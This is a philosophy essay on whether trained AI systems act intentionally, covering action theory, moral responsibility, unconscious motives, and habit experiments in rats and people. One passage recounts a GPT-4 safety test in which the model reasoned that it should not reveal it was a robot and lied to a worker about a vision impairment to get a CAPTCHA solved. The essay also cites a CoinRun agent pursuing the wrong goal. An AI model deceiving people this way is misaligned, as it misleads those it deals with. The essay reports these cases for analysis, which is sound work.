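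Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, classes making ten copies with winning a race and outliving an enemy, and contrasts it with things like cutting a strawberry in half. On his view, nobody is winning a race unless they will go on to win it, so you would have to know the future to know that you were winning. One of his suggestions is that nobody does such things intentionally. A runner intentionally takes part in the race and, if things go well, wins it. He also compares the man with the carbon paper to someone who happens to pick the winning lottery number. But pressing harder makes a legible tenth copy more likely, whereas nothing the lottery player does improves her chances. Bratman's video-game player also seems to hit his target intentionally, although he would have been foolish to count on it.

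Davidson kept a weaker requirement, that the agent know what he is doing under some description. The man with the carbon paper at least knows that he is writing.

A chatbot halfway through summarising a report can likewise say what it is doing. But its input includes the text it has written so far, so it may have inferred the answer from that text, as any reader could. To count as knowledge without observation, the answer would have to come from whatever is directing the writing. One could test for this by asking the chatbot what it is going to write before it starts, or by replacing part of its text with someone else's and asking whether it meant to write that. Experiments on models' reports about their own states try to separate these two sources.

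Requiring this kind of self-knowledge excludes many trained systems as engineers now build them, but nothing about training rules out such knowledge. The CoinRun player can't report anything, whereas a BDI program could print the current entry in its list of intentions. The same entry guides the program's next step, though few people would call this knowing.

### Could the state become conscious?

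A map of Lisbon is about Lisbon only because people use it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Intrinsic intentionality doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the example of a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C. The thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought means something to them.

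John Searle argued in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) that we have no notion of intrinsic intentionality apart from consciousness. According to his connection principle, an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious.

Searle's argument depends on what he called aspectual shape, which means that we always think of a thing in one way rather than another. A man who has never heard of chemical formulas can want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same stuff. Searle thought that no description of the man's neurons could settle which of these he wants. But while a desire is unconscious, it consists only of neurons. So in Searle's view, it is a desire for water because it can cause a conscious one.

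The principle allows for people who act on motives they can't report, provided those motives could in principle become conscious. It excludes any rules that cognitive scientists ascribe to vision and grammar but that nobody could ever become aware of. Searle wanted to explain these cases the way biologists since Darwin have explained useful traits. On his account, a mechanism in the brain causes a pattern of behaviour that is useful to the organism, but the brain doesn't represent a rule that produces the pattern. A similar explanation of the CoinRun player would mention the weights that cause its movements and the use its designers have for those movements, but no intention.

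Functionalists disagree, because they think a state's causes and effects make it a belief or a desire. They can distinguish wanting water from wanting H2O without mentioning consciousness. A man who wants water but not H2O reaches for a bottle labelled "water" and ignores one labelled "H2O". Similarly, a language model might answer a question about Mark Twain correctly but get it wrong when the question calls him Samuel Clemens. If such differences are enough for aspectual shape, an unconscious state can have it.

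Searle also has trouble explaining what unconscious states do. Suppose a man forgets his brother's birthday because he unconsciously resents him. The resentment has to be directed at his brother while it is having this effect. On Searle's account, it has only the power to cause a conscious resentment that would be directed at him. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) argues that unconscious states therefore lack the aspectual shape they need to explain anything psychological.

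The phrase "in principle" causes a further problem. Searle allowed that people could want water even if something blocked the desire from ever becoming conscious, presumably because the same brain state is conscious in the rest of us. But we can imagine people who are conscious of the rule by which many English speakers pronounce the "ng" in "singer" differently from the "ng" in "finger". By the same reasoning, our own use of that rule is merely blocked from consciousness, and the principle no longer excludes the rules it was meant to exclude.

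The connection principle alone doesn't exclude trained systems, since brains learn too. It would exclude them in principle only if no computer could be conscious. Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding. If he is right, further training won't help, because it only changes the numbers the program calculates with. Someone who thinks a computer could be conscious can accept the connection principle and still expect some future network to have intentions.

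One can also reject the requirement of consciousness and still exclude current systems. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose an account in which an agent's history, abilities and surroundings always influence what it does, and its actions change these in turn. They deliberately did not require life or consciousness. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that a combination of existing designs might be.

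### Meaning something by a reply

On Grice's account, a chatbot means something by its replies only if it intends to change the hearer's mind, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. When Ruth tells a visitor that the paint is wet, for example, she wants him to believe it because he sees that she is telling him so. She wouldn't be telling him anything if she let him find out by leaning on the fence.

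*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* argues that chatbots have no such intentions, although their words have meaning. One reason it gives is that the reward in training reflects the average preferences of paid raters, not the attitudes of the person using the chatbot. This is good evidence about what training strengthened, but it doesn't limit what the trained model can represent during a conversation, which could include the current user's attitudes.

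*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) sets a lower requirement for speakers, but still denies that language models meet it. Someone who says "I'll meet you at the bank" may mean the riverbank without being able to describe that intention. The paper calls such intentions implicit and says that, unlike digestion, they are not wholly inaccessible to consciousness. It therefore requires little self-knowledge, but its demand for consciousness is close to Searle's.

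Neither paper's conclusion follows from the other's. Words can have meaning because of how a community uses them, whatever the speaker intends. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that a language model's words could have meaning in this way. If it is right, a meaningful sentence from a chatbot is no evidence that the chatbot intended anything by it.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test of GPT-4 that provides some evidence on the other side. The model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

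A functionalist could call this a simple communicative intention. The written reasoning specified an effect on the worker's beliefs, and the reply was a means of producing it. The reply could work only if the worker recognised that the model was telling him about its eyesight, though he did not need to recognise why. However, people wrote the prompt that set the overall goal, and this was a single episode. The case for intention would be more convincing if the model had also told the truth to a worker who said he was happy to help robots.

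### Does sampling exclude choice?

Keshet's paper, published in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concerns moral responsibility. Its argument has five steps.

1. Only an agent whose actions express its commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
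4. Systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
5. Therefore, they are not morally responsible for what they do.

To support the first step, Keshet compares deliberately deceiving someone with causing harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deception expresses a commitment, so only the deceiver is open to blame. By "commitment" he means more than Bratman does. A person who intends to keep a promise has settled what to do, but if she fails, she can also recognise the failure and either accept or disown what she did. The third step treats free will as acting for reasons and owning the act, so free will doesn't require unpredictability.

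Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that language models lack intentions. A toddler who throws her cup on the floor may do it on purpose, yet we don't hold her morally responsible. Only the fourth step casts doubt on whether the models have intentions, because a system without any intrinsic intentionality would have nothing of its own to aim at.

To support that step, Keshet writes that a language model's operation is "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings". He is right that drawing each token at random adds no authorship, but a random draw can leave existing authorship intact, as it does for the shopper who tosses a coin between two brands of oats.

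The mapping from inputs to output probabilities doesn't exclude choice, because it doesn't specify what happens in between. We could in principle list the same mapping for a person, giving the probability of each movement for every possible history of what she has seen and heard. Like a description of her neurons, the list would omit her choices, but that wouldn't show that she never makes any. If such a mapping did exclude choice, it would exclude it in brains as well.

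Keshet could answer that a person also has intrinsic intentionality, which he allows may have a physical basis. But then the model is excluded because it lacks this intentionality, and the mapping adds nothing to the argument. He needs some other reason to think that the model lacks intrinsic intentionality.

Keshet gives several reasons for denying that a model owns its answers. One is that models learn from text alone and so never connect words with things, and he argues that models which also process images or sound still rely mostly on text. This is a claim about how well current systems work, and better training could make it false. Another reason is that training teaches a model only to predict text and involves no sampling. That is true of the first stage of training, but in training by reward a model also learns from the results of its own sampled answers. This removes that reason,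 though it doesn't prove that the model owns those answers.

Keshet also argues that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising reasons as reasons. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, defend breaking one in the next, and be unable to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but we expect them to give up one of the claims once they notice the contradiction, and to remember doing so. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations can apologise for the contradiction and repeat it the next day. This lack of memory is a serious obstacle to holding the chatbot accountable, but developers could in principle remove that obstacle.

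Keshet's answer to functionalists is weaker. He says that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between the inputs and the outputs, so they can deny that Block's lookup table has a mind. Keshet adds that functional organisation isn't enough without intrinsic significance, but that is what functionalists dispute.

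The demand for accountability therefore rules out trained systems in principle only if taking an action as one's own requires something they could never have, such as consciousness. If it requires only a lasting point of view from which a system can endorse, defend and correct what it does, the demand rules out current systems but not necessarily later ones.

### When the reward comes first

Sripada's 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He grants that a complex system trained by reward can deliberate, plan and make choices, but denies that it can be truly responsible for them.

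Suppose an agent's reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each outcome earns, gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent will go for the grapes only by mistake or because it doesn't know what its actions lead to. It can't learn to prefer the grapes, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. Sripada then imagines an agent whose reward function favours bad actions. It can't knowingly and competently do good, and it can't learn a better reward function, so it seems wrong to blame it.

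Adding randomness would only make the agent less predictable. A second reward function could select the first, but someone would have to specify the second in advance too. The agent could be rewarded for doing whatever morality requires, but it could equally have started with a reward for serving its own interests.

Sripada also considers an analogy with belief. People who start with different opinions can come to agree if they see enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different reward functions could also arrive at the right aims. He replies that opinions correspond to the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth, which change with learning. The reward function corresponds instead to accuracy, the fixed standard by which we revise opinions.

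His conclusion covers artificial agents with this design, and people too if our brains work the same way, which he finds plausible but calls an open empirical question. The argument therefore excludes reward-trained systems from responsibility in principle, but it doesn't distinguish them from people unless people learn differently. It also gives no reason to deny that such systems have intentions.

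Sripada's argument may not fit many trained networks. The CoinRun player that ran past the coin was competent at reaching the end of the level, but its reward function specified something else. Sripada would have to say that the network's estimates were inaccurate, but once training has stopped, nothing has to correct them, and the network may go on pursuing its own aim skilfully. The network didn't choose that aim either. Excusing it for that reason would rely on the philosopher Galen Strawson's older argument that to be responsible for an act, one must be responsible for the desires behind it. Sripada meant his own argument to work without that premise.

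## Unconscious preference and choice in people

People often explain someone's behaviour by a motive that person would deny. We may say that a guest arrived late because he didn't want to come, even though he sincerely blames the traffic. Searle's connection principle allows for such motives, provided they could become conscious. Philosophers mostly agree that unconscious motives exist, but they disagree about whether someone who acts on one acts intentionally.

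### Motives the agent does not see

Sigmund Freud thought that slips of the tongue carry out intentions the speaker has suppressed. In one of his examples, the president of the lower house of the Austrian parliament opened a sitting by declaring it closed. Freud believed the president expected nothing good from the sitting and wished it were already over. On this view, a slip happens when two intentions conflict and the one the speaker doesn't acknowledge briefly overrides the other.

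*On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017) quotes another of Freud's examples, a woman who longs for children and always reads "storks" where the page has "stocks". She knows about her wish but not its effect on her reading. The wish may well cause the mistake, but it doesn't make sense of the mistake in the way Davidson requires, because she doesn't believe that misreading will bring her a child. The president's slip is closer to an intentional act, since declaring a sitting closed is a way of closing it. But someone who intended to close the sitting would stand by his words, whereas people usually correct a slip as soon as they notice it.

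In *Unconscious motives and intentional action*, Ladner offers a test for such cases. An unconscious motive helps to make an action intentional if the agent would recognise it as her reason when honest and fully aware of it. Ladner imagines building a birdhouse and saying he does it because he loves birds, though he wouldn't bother if it didn't also keep him away from his wife and children. If he were honest with himself, he would admit that his main reason was wanting to be left in peace.

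Ladner contrasts this with an imaginary version of John Wilkes Booth, who shot Abraham Lincoln. Suppose Booth resented his own father, unconsciously associated Lincoln with him, and hated Lincoln partly for that reason. If Booth had discovered this, he would not have thought that resenting his father was a reason to shoot the president. The resentment helped cause the killing but was not part of what he was trying to do. If he had instead unconsciously wanted to become more famous than his father and brother, both celebrated actors, he would have had to admit that this was a reason to shoot Lincoln in a theatre.

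The philosopher David Velleman is less willing to count behaviour that comes from hidden motives as a person's own action. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that his grievances had hardened over the previous weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, which had sharpened his replies. His desires led to a decision and the decision led to his behaviour, without any accident like the waiter's shaking hands. Even so, Velleman thinks he did not fully act, because his resentment produced the remarks and he took no part in forming the decision or carrying it out.

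The same trouble can arise when the motive is conscious. Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who knows what he wants and where to buy it, but wishes he didn't want it and feels like a bystander as he goes to his dealer. Velleman thinks the agent's desire to act in accordance with reasons plays no part in either case. He says we act, rather than merely being moved, when that desire adds its force to one of our other motives.

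Ladner's test gives a different result for the quarrel. Grievances can be a reason to end a friendship, and an honest man in Velleman's position would presumably admit that they were his reason. The two philosophers could still agree that he answered his friend sharply on purpose, since he knew he was arguing and chose his words. Whether he also ended the friendship on purpose depends on whether a reason can be his own before he has had a chance to accept or reject it.

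### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although Huck believes, as his society does, that this is wrong. When he gets the chance to turn Jim in, he can't bring himself to do it, and he blames himself. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, suggests that Huck has gradually discovered that Jim is a human being like himself and his other friends, and that this moves him. If so, he does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, while believing that it is wrong.

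Arpaly also describes a less dramatic case, in which Ted thinks that drinking alcohol is immoral. When his friend Clarissa is in a crisis, he buys her a drink because he can see that it would help her to relax and talk. Ted knows that he wants to help Clarissa, so his motive is conscious, but he doesn't think of it as a moral reason. Huck may also know that he cares about Jim without seeing that this is a good reason to protect him.

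Neoptolemus and Huck Finn both act on purpose. When two men looking for runaway slaves ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says "white" to mislead them. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) questions the usual view that Huck acts against his own judgement, and argues instead for moral incapacity, which roughly means that someone's character makes a certain act impossible for them. That might explain why Huck didn't hand Jim over, but he still had to think of the lie and tell it. People can therefore be badly wrong about the value of their own reasons and still act on them intentionally.

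### Intentions nobody notices

People carry out many of their intentions without noticing them. Mele (2021) distinguishes distal intentions, such as intending to go to the pub tomorrow, from proximal intentions to do something now or to continue doing it. A driver on a familiar route may turn left while thinking about dinner. He turns on purpose, but he may not be aware of deciding or intending to turn.

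In *Effective Intentions* (2009), Mele allows for nonconscious proximal intentions of this kind, which don't require a Freudian unconscious that works against the conscious mind. He is cautious about whether they are strictly intentions, but thinks that something probably does the same basic job, at least sometimes without the agent's awareness. The driver's case is fairly mild, because if a passenger had asked, he could have said immediately that he was turning left. He would pass Anscombe's test of knowing what he is doing without observation, although he wasn't paying attention. The man who quarrelled with his friend couldn't have said that he was ending the friendship.

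In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2007) attributes some behaviour to "alief", a state more primitive than belief or imagination. A visitor who steps onto the glass floor of the Grand Canyon Skywalk may be sure that the glass will hold, yet tremble and want to get off. The visitor's alief links a representation (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and a behaviour (backing away), and the surroundings can activate it whether or not the visitor is conscious of it. An alief activates behaviour directly, whereas a belief moves us to act only in combination with a desire.

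*Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008) also describes an alief as roughly an innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. That is close to a description of a trained policy, so it matters whether behaviour that comes from an alief is intentional. Glüer and Wikforss point out that if the state that explains some behaviour is too different from belief, neither the explanation nor the behaviour is recognisably intentional. The visitor who backs away would then have done something more like flinching.

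Kwong (2012) replies in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. For example, the visitor may want very much not to fall and be a little less sure that the glass will hold than she says. She would then have backed away on purpose, for a reason she finds embarrassing.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and said they had chosen on quality. When asked whether position had affected their choice, they denied it. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this and similar studies that people have little insight into what causes their choices. In their view, people explain their own choices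 much as an outside observer would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), argue that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. The shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose they preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. The second pair would then replace the first, the third would replace the second, and they would end up choosing the fourth without considering position. In the same way, someone who views one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one has not been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

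This is a good reply, though a shopper who follows the rule may still not realise that it favours whatever she looks at last. Even if Nisbett and Wilson were right, she chose the stockings on purpose, because she thought they were the best. Her belief was false and she didn't know how she came to hold it, but Davidson's conditions don't require the belief to be true or require her to know where it came from.

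Newell and Shanks also report that later studies found that people predict their own responses better than observers do. How much insight people seem to have depends partly on how researchers ask. Slovic and colleagues asked 13 stockbrokers to rate how much each piece of information mattered to their choice of stocks, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the information's actual influence.

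Harries and colleagues asked doctors to recognise their own way of deciding instead of describing it. The doctors had made prescription decisions about 130 imaginary patients, and the researchers had calculated how much weight each doctor gave to features such as age and cholesterol. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of these weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they decided. On average, 48% included their own chart, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Doctors may therefore know something about how they decide that they would struggle to put into words, although about half missed their own chart.

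### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people can be wrong about which option they chose. They showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants often failed to notice the switch and explained why they preferred the rejected face. The researchers called this choice blindness.

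In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the same effect on a computer and also tested the reverse. Eighty people saw 38 pairs of faces for three seconds each. Images of playing cards then covered the faces, and participants moved a cursor to the card that hid the face they preferred. The computer showed them a face at that position and asked them to explain their choice. They could also press a button to say they preferred the other face.

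| What the computer did | Face shown | How often participants rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The one they wanted | 1.6% |
| Swapped the faces | The one they didn't want | 23% |
| Steered the cursor to the wrong card | The one they didn't want | 73% |
| Steered the cursor to the wrong card and swapped the faces | The one they wanted | 59% |

When the cursor had gone to the wrong place, most participants rejected the face they had wanted, and did so with high confidence. They were also less likely to choose that face when they saw the same pair again later. Vogel and colleagues take this as evidence against theories in which the brain keeps a clear record of what a person intended and compares each result with it. Participants may have worked out what they had wanted partly from where the cursor went.

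Participants who see two strangers' faces for three seconds may not form much of a preference to remember, and earlier studies found that the strength of a preference affects whether people notice a swap. The results also don't show that the original choice was unintentional, since a participant who moved the cursor towards a face because she liked it did so on purpose, whatever she said afterwards. They do show that a confident explanation of a choice is weak evidence of the intention behind it, because people can confidently explain a choice they never made.

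### Priming and the readiness potential

Some psychologists have tried to show that people can acquire a goal without knowing it. In a 2001 study by John Bargh and colleagues, participants solved a puzzle that contained words such as "succeed" and "strive", then did better on further puzzles than people who had seen neutral words. This is known as goal priming. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of these experiments and found no effect in either. Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies of word priming in 2016 and still found a small average effect on behaviour, but such an average can be too high if experiments that find no effect go unpublished.

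In an earlier and even better-known experiment by Bargh's group, people who read sentences containing words related to old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. According to Newell and Shanks, three other groups failed to reproduce this result. One of those groups, Doyen and colleagues, also asked participants which of four pictures showed the kind of person the words might have been about. Those who had read the words about old age were more likely to pick the elderly person, so they may have noticed the theme. Even if the effect were real, the participants' act would, in Davidson's terms, have been intentional under the description "walking down the corridor", but perhaps not under the description "walking slowly".

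Other experiments use images that appear too briefly for people to see. Hassin and colleagues showed Israelis their national flag for 16 milliseconds before asking them political questions, and reported that this affected their answers and how they voted in a general election. In a separate check, participants did no better than chance at telling the flag from a scrambled version. But Pratte and Rouder found that people do better on such checks when some easier images are included to keep them motivated, so some of Hassin's participants may have seen more than the check suggested.

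Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues describe further failures in *Free will without consciousness?* (2022). Two large projects, with 23 and 36 laboratories and over 5,000 participants between them, could not reproduce the key finding behind "ego depletion", the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Another famous study found that judges grant parole more often after a meal break, supposedly because they are less hungry. A later study found that prisoners with lawyers went first in each session, which could also explain the result.

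Mudrik and colleagues then ask what the studies would show if their findings were sound. They classified about 60 papers by what the participants were unaware of:

- **A factor.** The participant doesn't see the flag, or doesn't realise that she is tired.
- **The decision or action.** The participant doesn't know what she has decided or that she is carrying it out.
- **The connection between them.** A customer knows that a snack was in the middle of the shelf and that she took it, but not that its position influenced her.
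- **The process of deciding.** The driver turns left without noticing that he is making a decision.

The clearest effects of unseen images were on arbitrary decisions, such as whether to press the left or right button, where people have no reason to prefer either option. Unseen images could also influence which brand of drink people chose, but only if they were thirsty. Thirsty people already want a drink, so the image affects how they pursue that goal rather than giving them a new one.

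Mudrik and colleagues hold that an unconscious influence makes a decision less free to the extent that it stops people from controlling what they do or responding to reasons. For a convincing case of an unfree decision, they say, an unseen image would have to make people choose against their own preferences in a decision that mattered to them, and people would have to be unable to resist it even after learning about it. None of the studies they review shows this.

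In Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s, participants moved a hand whenever they liked and used a spot moving round a clock to report when they first felt the intention to move. Electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began to build up before the reported time, sometimes by as much as a second. Many people took this to show that the brain makes even the decision to move before the person is aware of it.

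In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues gave another explanation. Brain activity rises and falls at random, and someone with no reason to move at any particular moment may move when the activity reaches a certain level. If researchers line up many such movements and average the activity before them, they will see a gradual rise, even though no decision had occurred when the rise began. Newell and Shanks mention as a further problem that the readiness potential almost disappeared when participants moved without a clock to watch. In any case, Libet's participants had consciously agreed to move at some point, so even if they were not aware of choosing the moment, they were carrying out a distal intention that they knew about.

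### Three separate claims

It is easy to conclude that someone who was unaware of a mental preference, or of its influence, acted unintentionally. The third case in the table is invented. An employer knows that he likes people from his old college, hires one of them, and honestly believes that he considered only her experience.

| Case | Unaware of the preference? | Unaware of its influence? | Is the act intentional? |
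|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner builds a birdhouse, partly to avoid his family | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A woman who longs for children reads "storks" | No | Yes | No |
| An employer hires someone from his old college | No | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter notices that his wish to annoy a guest is making his hands shake, and drops the tray | No | No | No |

The employer and the woman who misreads the word are both aware of what they want and unaware of its influence, but only the employer acts on purpose. The waiter is aware of everything and still drops the tray unintentionally. So we can't tell whether an act is intentional just from what the person was aware of. We also need to know whether the person did it for a reason, and under what description.

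One could object that Ladner builds the birdhouse intentionally only because he also has a conscious reason, his love of birds. Ladner imagines a case in which the conscious reason has no effect: Booth wants only fame but has deceived himself into thinking that he cares about the South. This Booth is wrong about why he is shooting Lincoln, but he still shoots him on purpose. However, the example removes only his conscious reason, since he still knows that he is shooting Lincoln and consciously intends to do so.

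### From people to trained systems

All the participants in the studies that Mudrik and colleagues reviewed were conscious when they made their choices. The shoppers were consciously looking for good stockings, and Libet's participants were consciously following instructions. This evidence supports the view that people can act intentionally on preferences they are unaware of, but it can't show that a system with no conscious states could do so. Calling a network's preferences "unconscious" can make them seem more like people's unconscious preferences than they are. In another of Ladner's examples, Brutus is aware of his wish to save the Roman Republic but not of his envy of Caesar. If a network has no experiences, it isn't aware of any of its preferences.

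The implications for a network depend on what consciousness contributes in the human cases. Searle would say that an unconscious motive is mental only because it could become conscious. A functionalist would say that a conscious reason matters because of its connections with the person's other thoughts. For example, if a shopper learned that the stockings were identical, she would stop believing that hers were the best. On this view, an unconscious state with the same connections would matter just as much. It is hard to decide between these views by studying people, because their conscious states also tend to be the ones most closely connected with their other beliefs and desires.

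We can study those connections without first deciding whether a system is conscious. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* compares an unconscious influence to a blind man's guide dog. Suppose someone tells the man that the lights at a crossing are broken and change at random. The dog doesn't know this, so it still pulls him forward when the light is green. The man follows because, for all he knows, the dog is responding to a gap in the traffic. Together they have the information they need to ignore the light, but neither has all of it.

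This kind of isolation can appear in people's choices. Suppose an employer consciously thinks a candidate's sex is irrelevant but unconsciously prefers men. When two CVs differ only in the candidate's sex, he has no preference, because he can see that nothing else could be influencing him. But if one candidate has a PhD and the other an MBA, he chooses the man, whichever degree the man has. He feels drawn to the man's CV and can't tell how much of this is due to the degree.

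Learned reactions in people can respond to other information. In a 1970 experiment by Colgan, people learned to expect an electric shock after a signal. When Colgan told them that the signal no longer meant a shock was coming, their reaction became much weaker but didn't disappear. If a language model tends to pick the first option in a list, one could similarly tell it that the order is random and check whether the tendency weakens. If it did, the tendency would be responding to other information, as a belief or a reason should. Otherwise, it would be more like the guide dog's pull.

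Ladner's test is harder to apply to a trained system, because it depends on what an honest and fully self-aware agent would recognise as its reason. The CoinRun player can't recognise anything as its reason. A language model can easily name a motive as its reason, but that may not show the motive was its reason, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments also gave reasons for choosing faces they had rejected.

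## Habits and actions aimed at an outcome

Psychologists have to infer why a rat presses a lever from its behavior. The rat may represent the food that pressing will bring, and want it. Or, as Skinner thought, getting food after earlier presses may simply have made pressing more likely. Both explanations predict the same presses during training, but they make different predictions if the rat stops wanting the food before it can learn that pressing no longer brings something it wants.

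### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson used this idea as a test in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters paired the pellets with injections that made the rats ill, until the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group got the pellets and the injections at separate times, so those rats still liked the pellets. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets.

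The test has to withhold the pellets, because otherwise a rat with nothing but a habit could press, taste a pellet, and learn from the bad result to press less. Unrewarded pressing declines in any case, but a mere habit should decline equally fast in both groups. According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, moderately trained rats work less for a food they no longer want. This is hard for Skinner's account to explain, because both groups had the same history of rewarded presses, and the illness followed eating, not pressing.

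De Wit and colleagues explain that a fall in the food's value should directly affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces the food and uses its current evaluation of the food to decide whether to press. This test is similar to Ward and colleagues' test for intention, except that theirs makes the outcome certain instead of worthless.

### A belief and a desire

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate their 1990 proposal that we should explain an animal's action by intention only if experiments show that it rests on a belief and a desire, the same pair of attitudes as in Davidson's account. The animal must believe that the action causes the outcome, so it should act differently when the experimenter changes that connection. It must also want the outcome, so it should act differently when the outcome loses its value.

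Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that nobody can test a single belief in isolation, because changing the background assumptions can always rescue a hypothesis that seems to have failed. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give an example from their own field. A rat that is thirsty instead of hungry should value sugar solution differently, but its behaviour changes only if it has already tasted the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rat had no desire for the solution. So passing the test is better evidence for a desire than failing it is against one.

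Allen and Bekoff also thought that the proposal neglected animals' evolution and natural surroundings. They considered chicks that kept approaching a food bowl even though approaching it made them less likely to get food. The chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching worked.

Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal predicted food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked at the signal. The pigeon pecked, so food stopped following the signal and the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but the pigeon started pecking again.

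Their answer to the point about evolution applies equally to trained networks. Evolution makes behaviour look sensible in the situations an animal normally meets, whether or not the animal has reasons of its own. To find out whether it does, we need to test it where the usual connections no longer hold, as Langosco and colleagues did with a trained network when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley thinks animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting that they can't carry over to other contexts. A rat could then press a lever for a reason while knowing little about causes in general. If so, an animal or a network might be goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another, and we should be careful about applying either label to the whole system.

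### What practice does

After extensive training, rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. De Wit and colleagues follow the usual practice of defining such behaviour as a habit, meaning that the box and the lever now trigger it regardless of how much the rats want the food.

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show the same change in people. In a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce this effect five times, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's study, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. Some practised each response twice and others 33 times.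 The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

*The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that the apparent habits in Tricomi's procedure came from a failure to make the reward unattractive enough, rather than from people forming habits so quickly that even the short training produced them. A person who still quite likes crisps after eating a large bag of them has a good reason to press for more. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, hasn't solved the problem either.

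Some newer methods have worked better. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game and found that longer training made people less sensitive to the outcome's loss of value. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in about an hour, though its first version had to exclude around half the participants. So people probably form habits of this kind, but a given amount of repetition may not produce one.

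Calling an action a habit also doesn't show that it is unintentional. Mele's driver turns left out of habit, but he also does so on purpose, because he is going home. If he made the same turn when he meant to go to the dentist, he would say he hadn't meant to. The same habit can therefore help carry out an intention or interfere with it. A rat that presses a lever for food that made it ill is more like the driver who turns toward home by mistake, except that we have no independent evidence of what else the rat meant to do.

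### Stored values and computed values

Computer scientists have two kinds of learner that behave roughly like the rat before and after overtraining. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each reward. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, and works out the value of an action from these when it has to choose. ("Model" here means a model of the surroundings, not a language model.)

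Suppose a rat can press a lever for sugar, which it values at 1, or pull a chain for grain, which it values at 0.6. Both kinds of learner choose the lever. Then the sugar makes the rat ill, and the sugar's value falls to 0.

| | Lever | Chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, before the illness | 1 | 0.6 | Lever |
| Stored values, after the illness | 1 | 0.6 | Lever |
| Computed values, before the illness | 1 | 0.6 | Lever |
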